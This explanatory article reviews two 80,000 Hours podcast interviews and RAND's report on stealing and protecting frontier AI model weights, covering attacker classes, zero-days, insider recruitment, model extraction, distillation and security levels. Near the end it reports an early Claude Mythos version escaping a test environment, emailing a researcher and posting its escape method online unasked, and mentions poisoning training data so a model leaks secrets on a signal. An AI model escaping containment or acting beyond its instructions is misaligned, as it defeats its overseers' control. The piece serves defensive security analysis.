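# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on information security and the theft of AI model weights

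## The two interviews and why model weights are worth stealing

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a series of long interviews about large global problems and careers that address them. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that two students about to leave Oxford started in 2011 to give free career advice to people who want to do as much good as they can. It is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. The organisation is part of the effective altruism movement and gets most of its money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Since early 2025, it has concentrated on careers that deal with the risks of advanced AI. Two of the podcast's episodes, about two years apart, are about whether AI companies can stop others from copying the models they spend heavily to build.

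Rob Wiblin recorded the first interview, with Nova DasSarma, on 31 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and it came out on 14 June as episode 132. DasSarma was then lead systems architect at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. She was responsible for its computer security and for getting as much useful work as possible out of its computing clusters. She had also co-founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a nonprofit that was building a cluster for academic safety researchers. 80,000 Hours reissued the episode on 31 January 2025 as *Nova DasSarma on why information security may be critical* (2025).

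Episode 195, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), followed on 1 August 2024. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Nevo, and Keiran Harris produced the episode. Nevo directed the Meselson Center at RAND, a large American research organisation. The centre works on biological threats and emerging technologies. His team had just finished a long study of how someone might steal a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and he draws on it for most of what he says in the interview.

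### How RAND made its report

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the study they discuss, is a report that RAND (2024) published earlier that year. Nevo wrote it with four RAND colleagues and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and the work took more than a year. The team consulted 32 experts, which Nevo rounds to about 30. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. The others were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The team also reviewed several hundred written sources.

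From all this they compiled a list of ways to steal weights. They included a method if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely. For a few methods that only some states use, they relied on several experts who said that real cases existed but were not public. The experts then rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, saw the draft ratings, and argued over them in workshops. The final scores are a rough midpoint of the experts' opinions, not a calculated average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The team used the ratings to define five levels of defence, one for each class of attacker.

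The report organises the judgement of experts, more than half of whom had worked inside the companies in question. It is a good basis for saying what those companies lacked in 2024, but a weaker one for saying what the best state hackers can do. RAND found that its experts agreed much less about those hackers than about ordinary criminals.

### What a thief takes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long chain of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start random. During training, a program repeatedly has the network predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training, the weights stay fixed and are stored in a set of files. Anyone who has the files, a description of the network's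 structure (its architecture) and enough suitable chips can run the model.

Ordinary customers don't have access to these files. They send a request to the company's servers, through a website or a programming interface (API), and get an answer back. The company can log the request, refuse it or close the account. Some people still misuse models this way. Nevo recalls in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that less than a month after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, someone used it to build ChaosGPT, an agent with the goal of destroying humanity. It did not get far, and OpenAI could have cut off whoever ran it because the agent depended on OpenAI's servers. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's servers, and the company has no way to get the copy back.

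Rodriguez had expected the code or the algorithms to matter more than the weights. Nevo agreed that they need protection too, but RAND suggests starting with the weights because they are easier to defend. An architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites anyway. Weight files are large, and most people who use a model at work don't need to read them.

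### The argument for their value

In the 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, DasSarma said that training leaves a company with "a couple of gigabytes that costs millions to produce", and that bad actors will want it.

Nevo compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. To produce the weights of a frontier model, a developer needs thousands of years of chip time, an enormous amount of text (rumoured to be more than ten terabytes for GPT-4) and all the techniques its researchers have found for making training work. The estimates he cited put training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. At that rate, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for about 16 trillion tokens of output. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run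 the model. The thief may also have to work out the architecture, but Nevo called such extra work "fairly small potatoes".

Those prices are out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. It got the same figure from the rental price of the chips as from their depreciation plus the electricity. The final training run is also the smaller part of the expense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments and other research.

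Valuing a stolen model at ten times its training run seems too simple, because the thief gets what the research produced but very little of the research itself. He can learn little from the weights about how they were developed, and he would still have to work that out to build the next model. Epoch AI makes a related point that honest competitors can reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost once they know what works. An able rival therefore saves less by stealing a model than the victim spent developing it.

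The estimate of model size has held up less well than the dollar figures. In its notes to the DasSarma episode, 80,000 Hours wrote that a cutting-edge model may take up only a few gigabytes and run on an ordinary laptop. That was already doubtful in 2022, because GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which Our World in Data translates into roughly 700 gigabytes on disk. For GPT-4, RAND cites an estimate in the terabytes. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the largest reported models have stayed near one trillion parameters for three years, which comes to between two and four terabytes at common levels of precision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their parameter counts, so the true sizes may be larger. Larger files help the defender, because a company can notice or slow down a transfer of terabytes more easily than one of gigabytes, but they don't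 change the economics of theft much, since four terabytes still fit on a portable drive.

Nevo's half a cent is the right figure for a small group with a few questions to ask, but serving millions of people takes data centres, which nobody can steal over a network. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That sum covers more than answering customers, but it gives an idea of the scale. A thief with few chips could serve only a few users, which may be enough for a hacking campaign or a weapons project but is nowhere near enough to replace an AI company.

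Nevo cares more about the other half of the argument, which is about control. A thief who runs the model on their own machines escapes the company's monitoring and can also remove the safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the weights, so someone who has the weights can undo this with further training (fine-tuning) on examples of compliance. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now named Coefficient Giving, makes much the same point in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a compilation that reuses parts of both interviews. He says that whatever the developer did to make the model behave, the thief can "train that right out".

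### Whether stolen models go out of date

In February 2022 hackers took several gigabytes of data from Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use. When Wiblin asked DasSarma in the 80,000 Hours interview how bad this was, she said it was less bad than it looked. Turning designs into working chips takes people who can run a chip factory, and by the time a thief had managed it, Nvidia would "have moved on". Her first reason does not apply to model weights, which are already a finished product when they are stolen, but her second might.

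Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights are of limited value if a better model soon replaces the stolen one. In the transcript by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that a model's age matters if the concern is which country has the strongest models for its economy, though he thought a theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage". He thought age hardly matters if the concern is that someone will use a model to do something terrible. A model that can help to kill large numbers of people can still do so after its maker has released a better one.

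The first part of that reply can now be checked. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models for free. A thief therefore gains the stolen model's lead over the best free one, and several people have measured that lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a common index of benchmarks and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

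Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. The second range is probably the better guide to what a thief would gain, because developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not. All four estimates compare open models with closed ones, but Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and an intruder might steal one of those.

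Even so, the lead looks like months, perhaps close to a year, rather than years. It may not have been years when Nevo spoke, either. Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B the week before the episode came out, and Raschka puts that model only 71 days behind the closed frontier. Nevo's phrase makes more sense for a state that would otherwise have to train its own models from scratch, but no state has to do that when open models are available.

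A few months can still matter a lot. Epoch AI compares its four-month gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the 80,000 Hours compilation, Karnofsky uses this point to argue for defence, because if better security delays a state by some months, the developer may have a stronger system by the time the theft succeeds. A thief who stays inside the network and copies each new model as it appears would not be left with an outdated one.

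The open-weight gap creates a different difficulty for Nevo's second answer, about catastrophic misuse, which is otherwise sound. Suppose a closed model becomes able to help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. If open models follow within four to ten months and their developers publish them as usual, the group can wait for one instead of stealing the closed model. Guarding the closed model then gives others only those months to prepare, unless open-weight developers hold back models with the same ability. RAND allows for this. It sees no value in securing copies of a model that is already public, and it lists the availability of similar capabilities elsewhere as a factor in deciding how much security a model needs.

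### The Llama and Miqu leaks

In 2022 Wiblin asked DasSarma whether anyone had ever stolen a machine learning model. She could not think of a case, but added that a victim would have kept it quiet. By 2024 RAND counted at least one, "and arguably two", irreversible leaks of models among the most capable of their time.

The first was Meta's original Llama, in 2023. Nevo tells Rodriguez and Harris that Meta was giving the weights to more or less anyone who asked, and planned to release them openly anyway. Someone who had the weights posted them online. The second was Miqu, in early 2024, a model close to the one that the French company Mistral sold as Mistral Medium. Mistral had shared it quite freely with clients, and an employee of one client uploaded it anonymously to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" and suggested,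 on the page where the file had appeared, that the uploader might consider giving credit.

Nevo thought the Llama case showed how easily people who have a model's weights can get around the safeguards a company has trained into it. But he considered both cases weak evidence about security. Neither company treated the files as something it had to protect, and nobody had to break in. The leaks don't show how well a company that guards its best model would hold up against a capable, well-funded attacker, which is the situation the RAND team studied.

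Rodriguez summed up that situation as all of a company's employees and leaders wanting to keep the weights from getting out. Nevo agreed, except with the word "all". He said a company can never know that everyone who works for it wants this, and that this is a big part of the problem.

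## Who might steal the weights, and how

In the 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, DasSarma sorted the people who might go after Anthropic's models into individuals (including "motivated people within your organization"), criminals who want money, and states. A criminal group had recently broken into Microsoft and Okta, a company that handles logins for other businesses, and Anthropic was watching for similar attacks. Wiblin doubted that a respectable American rival would steal a model, because of the legal trouble and because it could more easily hire people or buy the service. DasSarma agreed, but added that in some countries there isn't much difference between the criminals and the state.

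A company can use this list to see whom to worry about, but not to work out how much security it needs. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that people often talk as if weights were simply secure or insecure. His team wanted to know what it takes to stop each kind of attacker, so it needed finer classes.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, sort operations rather than people, mainly by the staff, time and money behind each one. The figures below come from the written definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full.

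| Class | People | Time | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying the same trick on many websites |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | A well-known criminal gang, or a disgruntled employee |
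| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | A state-sponsored hacking group |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that matter most to a leading state |

In the interview, Nevo gave the same budgets but larger teams, with dozens of people for OC3, hundreds for OC4 and thousands for OC5. The difference hardly matters, because RAND intends the classes as rough points on a continuous scale.

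Nevo puts a lone employee in the same class as a criminal gang because both can get past a company's first line of defence, so the measures against them overlap and cost roughly the same. The employee has far less money and hacking skill, but starts with access that the gang would have to work to get.

The same country can also appear in both the OC4 and OC5 rows. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and Nevo says getting caught in one isn't a disaster for them. He compares OC4 operations to a country's army and OC5 operations to its special forces. So a company has to ask how badly a state wants its model.

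### The experts' disagreement

Researchers know a lot about OC1 and OC2 attacks. They see tens of thousands every year, and capable companies usually stop them. There are fewer examples of OC3 attacks, and Nevo says there is "huge uncertainty" about the levels above that. Some experts his team consulted said standard industry practice would protect a company against even the most capable states, while others said nothing physically possible would stop those states.

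Nevo rejects both views. He thinks the evidence plainly rules out the optimistic one, because states have already broken into too many well-defended places. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Against the pessimists, he says that states have never obtained some of the information they are known to have wanted.

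He gave no example, but Wiblin had suggested one to DasSarma two years earlier, the secret keys that underpin the internet's domain name system. Their keepers store them offline in a guarded vault that several people have to open together, and as far as DasSarma knew, nobody had ever stolen them. She pointed out that the comparison is imperfect, because the keys are tiny and their keepers rarely need them, whereas an AI company uses its weights constantly.

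DasSarma was closer to the pessimists, at least about the present. In 2022 she said, "If we were to produce AGI in our kitchen, it would be stolen." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. She thought companies could build systems that resist such attacks much better if they had more time.

RAND's scores for how feasible each method is are based on an average technology company with ordinary security, so they may overstate how feasible the attacks are against a company that guards its best model. They also count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. On the other hand, many of the national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know of never become public. If so, the public record makes states look less capable than they are. That seems plausible,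 but outsiders can't check it.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed

RAND lists 38 methods for stealing weights, in nine categories. A company can block 37 of them and still lose its weights to the last one, so Nevo hesitated when Rodriguez asked which worried him most. He began with the most ordinary, in which an attacker uses a flaw in some program to run code on an employee's computer, moves from there to the company's servers, and copies the weights out.

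An update may fix a flaw that the program's maker knows about, but there is no update for a zero-day, a flaw that the attacker found first. DasSarma's example was an attack on Apple's iMessage by a state she didn't name. The victim did not have to click on anything. The attackers sent a file in an old image-compression format that lets a file define its own patterns. They used those patterns to build logic gates, the basic parts of a computer, and then a working computer inside the program that was unpacking the image. The only defences DasSarma could suggest were to give phones no access to anything important or to have no phones, and few sizeable organisations would accept either.

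Zero-days are hard for one person to find, but Nevo pointed out that states can "cheat". He said a Chinese regulation requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. It also heavily punishes sharing the flaws with almost anyone else. A capable attacker can also break into the channels through which researchers report flaws to software makers and read each new report as it arrives.

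The number of zero-days a thief has matters because companies usually defend themselves with several barriers in a row. Three barriers work well against someone with one or two zero-days, but much less well against someone with 50 or 100. AI companies may be easier targets than most. Nevo called machine learning software "shockingly insecure" and blamed the industry's hurry. Some widely used tools come with a warning that they are not meant for secure environments.

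States may also know whole methods of attack that nobody else has thought of. Academics discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break encryption, in the late 1980s. IBM later revealed that it had known of the method since the mid-1970s, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications, had known even earlier. Nevo reasonably argues that defenders should allow for such surprises, though they can't do much to prepare for attacks that nobody can describe to them.

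### Breaking in through a supplier

An attacker who can't get into a company directly can try to get in through its suppliers. Nevo's main example is the hack of SolarWinds, which began in 2019. SolarWinds sells software that other organisations use to manage their networks. The attackers, whom Nevo identifies as a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, probably reached SolarWinds through firms that resell Microsoft products. They then tampered with the system that assembles SolarWinds' programs from source code, so customers received a version with a backdoor (a hidden way in) that didn't appear in the code the developers saw.

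According to Nevo, 18,000 organisations installed the compromised SolarWinds update. The attackers chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and NATO, and directed the work inside each one by hand. They had about 14 months before anyone noticed. During the same period, China was using a different SolarWinds flaw to get into several American government agencies.

AI companies depend on suppliers at least as much as the victims did, since the software for training models uses a huge number of packages written by outsiders. But the comparison may overstate how easily a thief could take weights this way. Terabytes of weights leaving a network would stand out more than the emails, documents and certificates the attackers copied, which look like ordinary traffic. However, 14 months would give a thief a long time to move a large file slowly.

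### Recruiting insiders

DasSarma thought that the most effective attack is to befriend someone. A pleasant person you met at a party asks to come into the building, plugs a device into a computer, "and you're done". She thought that people with the most access are often the hardest to fool, and that an attacker would do better to target someone in operations, or a guard who uses the office wifi.

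Her advice was to keep organisations small, check people's backgrounds and make sure that they share the organisation's aims. Nevo's account of how intelligence services recruit casts some doubt on the last part. A competent recruiter finds out what an employee believes and invents a story to match it, whereas employers imagine a stranger offering millions to betray those beliefs, and trust their staff to refuse. Someone who thinks that AI should belong to everyone hears from a group that wants to share it, someone who wants more openness meets a supposed journalist who only wants to report on what the model can do, and someone who thinks that AI is moving too fast is told that a leak would make the race less profitable. Strong convictions therefore don't protect a company against this kind of recruitment, and may help the recruiter.

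Sometimes the recruiter doesn't have to lie. Ana Montes openly disagreed with American policy in Central America while she had a clerical job at the Department of Justice. Cuban intelligence noticed and approached her, and she passed it American secrets from 1985 to 2001.

Other intelligence services use threats. Nevo says some countries jail or torture the relatives of people who refuse to cooperate, and he expects most employees would give in. A recruiter can also set up blackmail by asking for small favours that break minor rules, until the employee has done enough to fear exposure. A patient state might even train a good candidate and have them apply for a job.

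Nobody knows how common any of this is at AI companies. Both sides keep such cases quiet, and there is much less academic research on spies than on software. But RAND's experts, who disagreed about much else, generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about protecting a company's research ideas, which someone can give away in a conversation, and those experts again worried most about human intelligence.

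### Working out a model from its answers

A thief might be able to steal the weights without entering the company, through model extraction. In this attack, the thief sends the model a large number of queries and works out the weights from the answers. Opinions among RAND's experts ranged from thinking this would be trivial to thinking it mathematically impossible.

Nevo considers the argument from information the best one on the impossible side. If the weights contain 10 trillion bits, nobody can recover them all from a billion bits of output. But he doubts that a thief needs all of them. Models still work reasonably well when their owners store each weight in four bits instead of 16, which cuts the total to a quarter. Many frontier models also consist of several "experts", perhaps eight, of which only some handle a given piece of text. If one expert is enough for what the thief wants, that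 leaves an eighth of the quarter:

10 trillion × 1/4 × 1/8 ≈ 312 billion bits

Nevo assumed that ChatGPT had 100 million users a day and sent each of them at least 1,000 bits, for a total of 100 billion bits a day. A thief who received 10% of that output would collect 10 billion bits a day and reach 312 billion in about a month, though Nevo said "a couple of months". Without the two reductions, it would take 1,000 days.

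Both reductions are generous to the thief. The experts in such a model usually share many of their layers, and the model switches between them from one word to the next, so a thief can't simply copy one on its own. Ordinary text is also predictable, so it carries less information than its size suggests. Nevo claimed only that the information limit can be met. The thief would still need a way to turn answers into weights, and Nevo knew of no attack that had taken a whole frontier model. In the closest attack, published in 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, some at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, recovered a single layer of OpenAI models through the public API.

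Nevo warned against taking comfort from this, and compared neural networks to the functions that protect secret keys in mobile phones. Cryptographers designed those functions so that nobody could work out the key from the output. Researchers recovered the keys anyway, at first with at least 50,000 queries and a few years later with eight. Nobody has designed a neural network to resist this kind of attack. When Rodriguez pointed out that a phone's key is tiny next to a model, Nevo conceded that this limits the comparison.

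### Distillation on an industrial scale

In distillation, an attacker trains their own model to imitate a better model's answers. Unlike extraction, this doesn't require the weights to match. Developers routinely distill their own models. In 2024 Nevo thought it broadly reasonable to worry less about distillation, since the copy is usually worse than the original, but he called it plausible that it would become a major concern.

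In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named those companies and three more, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes requests routed through chains of resellers to hide their origin, and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. It also says that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

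These campaigns make the traffic volume in Nevo's calculation seem less far-fetched. At 1,000 bits an answer, 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion bits, about a twentieth of what the calculation requires. If the answers averaged 500 words, they would come to more than 312 billion bits as stored text. Nobody has shown how to recover the weights from those answers.

It is harder to say how much the accused companies gained. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much it contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Moonshot makes the open model that trails the closed frontier by about three months. If distillation is even part of the reason the gap is that small, competitors can get some of a closed model's value from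 its answers, however well its developer protects the weights.

### AI that finds the flaws

In 2022 Wiblin asked DasSarma whether machine learning would make security better or worse. She called it a hard question and guessed better, though she expected "some growing pains". Researchers who look for flaws would get stronger tools, and AI might help programmers prove mathematically that their code has none. Wiblin had heard a similar argument, that if attackers can use a model to find flaws, defenders can use it to find and fix them.

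Four years later, in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Wiblin (2026) went through some 300 pages that Anthropic had published on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One of them, in the server system FreeBSD, was 17 years old and let an attacker take over a machine without a password. Anthropic's previous model could turn a flaw it had found in the Firefox browser into a working attack 1% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert days. Carlini, who had since joined Anthropic, said he had found more bugs with it in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life.

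This fits both halves of DasSarma's answer. In line with the hopeful argument, Anthropic held the model back from the public and gave it to 12 large technology and finance companies so that they could repair their software first. But when Wiblin recorded the episode on 9 April, only about 1% of the flaws had been fixed, because finding them had become much faster than fixing them. The head start was also not going to last. OpenAI was already reporting similar results, and if open models follow closed ones by four to ten months, as the various estimates suggest, anyone could have a comparable model between August 2026 and February 2027, unless developers deliberately leave the hacking skills out.

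Mythos also makes RAND's table harder to apply. The table measures attackers in people, months and dollars, but Mythos could write in hours attacks that experts said would have taken them weeks. A lone professional with such a model might do some of what RAND expected from a gang of ten. The model wouldn't give them a state's spies or its power to tap communications, so the top of the table seems less affected than the middle. A thief who stole the weights of a model like Mythos would also have a very good tool for further thefts.

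The five classes cover only attacks by people, but AI systems can now break through security barriers themselves. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos to try to escape from a closed environment. It got onto the internet and emailed a researcher. It then posted its method on several public websites without being asked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see a less obvious danger in the AI tools that companies give their own staff. A coding assistant that can read most of a company's code might show an employee secrets that the employee isn't permitted to see, and an outsider might tamper with a model's training data so that it leaks secrets when given a signal.

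## What it would take to protect the weights

DasSarma was talking about the defences of 2022 when she said someone would steal an AGI built "in our kitchen", and she expected defences to improve with time. In the meantime, she recommended mostly ordinary measures to 80,000 Hours.

A company should give its staff computers that it owns and configures, ideally all of one kind. A hole in the Windows firewall can't hurt a company that runs only Macs, and a malicious file that someone opens on a home computer still has to get onto their work computer. The company should also stop treating its office network as safe and make people prove who they are each time they open something, wherever they are. She credited this approach to Google. Anthropic never had a trusted office network because it started during the pandemic, with people working from home.

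Training leaves behind many intermediate copies of a model. DasSarma advised encrypting the unused ones and moving them to cold storage, an archive that takes hours to return a file. The company can set an alarm for unexpected requests. It should let few people reach the weights directly and use software to flag odd behaviour, such as a login from Nebraska when all the staff are in San Francisco. These measures leave fewer copies for a thief to find and give the company more chances to notice an attempt. They do less to protect the copy that answers customers, which has to stay online.

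### Proving that software has no flaws

DasSarma's longer-term hope was formal verification. A programmer writes an exact description of what a program should do, then a mathematical proof that the code does that and nothing else, whatever input it gets. Ordinary testing tries only some inputs, and attackers look for strange ones that nobody tried. By 2022, people had verified only small programs, such as microkernels (the minimal core of an operating system), because the proofs become much harder as programs grow. DasSarma thought machine learning might help.

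That looks more realistic now that AI models can write long proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The labour of writing proofs may hold verified software back less than it did in 2022. Someone still has to specify correctly what the program should do, and proofs about software don't prevent employees from taking bribes. RAND calls for formal verification only at its highest security level, and only for the hardware most important for protecting the weights.

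### The five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Two-step login, antivirus software, updates within two weeks, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, physical security keys, break-in tests by an outside firm |
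| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders (OC3) | Restricted ways of using the weights, background checks, two people to approve sensitive code, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Separate storage with a physical limit on outgoing data, confidential computing, a security team of about 100, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network or purpose-built tamperproof hardware, armed guards, eight independent layers |

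An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others have failed. The number rises because better attackers have more zero-days.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the levels contain 167 measures in all. He doesn't expect a company to adopt exactly these, but it needs something comparable, because a thief will use whichever gap is left. Rodriguez also mentioned seven top priorities. The list in RAND's summary has eight, but the last, confidential computing, comes with a warning that it is harder than the rest. The other seven are:

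- a security plan aimed specifically at theft of the weights
- a small number of controlled copies
- fewer people with access
- interfaces that make copying difficult
- a programme against insider threats
- several layers of defence
- tests by skilled outsiders

Most of these belong to SL3. RAND thought companies could do most of them within about a year. That would go much of the way towards stopping gangs and insiders but would leave companies exposed to states. RAND suggested perhaps five years, or until about 2029, for the defences against the most capable states.

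RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what would work at all.

### How many people can read the weights

Nevo said that even the companies he thought most serious about security gave hundreds of people access to the weights. He asked Rodriguez to imagine a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 employees, which he considered more trust than anyone could really have in that many people. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is:

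0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

Nevo gives 37%, and either way the chance of at least one leak is almost two-thirds. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| People with access | Confidence in each | Chance of no leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 82% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.004% |
| 500 | 99.99% | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each person behaves independently. Colleagues have the same employer and may have the same recruiters and grievances, so they are more likely to stay loyal together, or turn together, than the calculation assumes. If all 50 always acted alike, the chance of no leak would be 98%. Nevo's figure is therefore near the pessimistic end of the range for the confidence he assumes in each person.

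The 98% figure is also an illustration, with no evidence or time period given. If it were right, a company that gave 300 people access should expect six of them to steal the weights. Companies hide such cases, but nobody has publicly reported anything like that, so the true risk per person is probably much lower.

Nevo's advice to limit access still holds. When the risks are small, the chance of a leak is roughly the number of people with access multiplied by the risk from each. Cutting access from 500 people to 50 therefore helps about as much as making everyone ten times more trustworthy, and it is much easier. Some of RAND's experts said weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

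### Letting staff use the weights without copying them

Nevo accepts that hundreds of people at a large developer need to work with the weights. But he argues that they don't need to be able to read the weights to use them, just as customers don't. He and RAND suggest three ways to apply the same restriction to staff.

The most restrictive approach is to allow only approved code. Security specialists check each program, and the server that holds the weights runs only those that pass. Checking is hard because a function that returns one weight on request looks harmless, but an employee can call it repeatedly to get all of them.

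Researchers who need more freedom could run any code they like on a secure server that limits how much comes out. Nevo suggested 100 bits a second, since people can't take in information faster than that anyway. A chart sent as a picture would use far too many bits, so the server would send only the numbers and the researcher's own computer would draw it. For a model of 10 trillion bits, or 1.25 terabytes, a thief would need:

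10 trillion ÷ 100 = 100 billion seconds ≈ 3,200 years

Even with the two reductions from Nevo's calculation about model extraction, which cut the total to 312 billion bits, stealing the weights would take about a century. But these times are for one person. RAND gives the example of 50 accounts that can each output one gigabyte a month. A thief with one account would need 83 years to take a terabyte. With all 50, the thief would need 20 months, or five months for a copy compressed from 16 bits per weight to four. RAND also suggests limiting the combined output of all users to 1% of the size of the weights per year. This would prevent such a theft, so the combined limit matters more than the individual one. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and cheap and others thought useless and very harmful to legitimate work.

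Some researchers may need to read large parts of the weights freely, such as those in interpretability, who study what happens inside a model. For them, RAND proposes a room whose computers have no outside connections and where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. Cutting the network cable isn't enough because, as Nevo pointed out, anyone can buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that lets an attacker control a computer wirelessly. These rooms are expensive, and at SL3 RAND would admit at most 50 people to them. It would give at most 100 people the limited-output access and let only 20 copy the weights.

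In 2024, many of the tools researchers used for debugging and interpretability needed full access, so they did not work under any of these arrangements. A company that adopts the restrictions therefore has to rebuild some of its tools as well as change its permissions.

### Confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt data when they send or store it. But a chip normally can't compute with encrypted data, so an intruder can wait until the company decrypts the weights and copy them then. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the chip is using them.

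A protected area in the hardware creates an encryption key and never releases it. The company stores the weights in a form that only this key can unlock. When a request arrives, the protected area checks that the program it is about to run carries a valid signature showing that the company approved it. It then decrypts the weights inside itself, calculates the answer and sends out only that. It will not run a program that would send out the weights or the key. Someone who has taken over the rest of the machine finds only encrypted weights.

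Homomorphic encryption, a more ambitious method, computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow for large models. Confidential computing adds little delay once the equipment is in place. Nevo was surprised by how uniformly the industry supported it.

He also warned Rodriguez and Harris that it isn't complete protection. It doesn't stop people from misusing the model through the normal interface, distilling it, or trying to extract it from its answers. The company still has to trust whoever approves the code. Someone could also tamper with a chip before it reaches the data centre, or use a side channel, which is a physical trace of the calculation. For example, one common type of encryption uses a different amount of electricity to multiply two numbers than to square one, so an attacker who measures the current can work out the key.

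Physical access was another weakness in 2024. Nvidia's H100, the only graphics chip that then supported the method, was not designed to resist physical attacks. RAND therefore asks for physical protection at SL4. For SL5, it describes a sealed device that holds the weights, can run and fine-tune the model, and has no way to output the weights. RAND knew of nobody who had built one.

### What makes a test credible

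Nevo said there is no good way to show from first principles that a system is secure, and that one badly written line of code can undo all the other protections. So he recommends hiring a red team, a group of people who try to break in. In AI, the term often means people who test a model's behaviour, but here they test the company's security.

A test is of little use if the team is much weaker than the attacker it stands in for. The team needs money, time, and people who can break into buildings and deceive employees as well as hack. No company can hire a state's thousand specialists, but it can give the team some of what those specialists would have obtained, such as passwords and a description of the defences. Nevo also suggests giving the team a few cards that each count as a zero-day, which it can play to get past a barrier. If the team then reaches the weights, the company can't dismiss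 the result because of the cards, since a state would have had actual zero-days.

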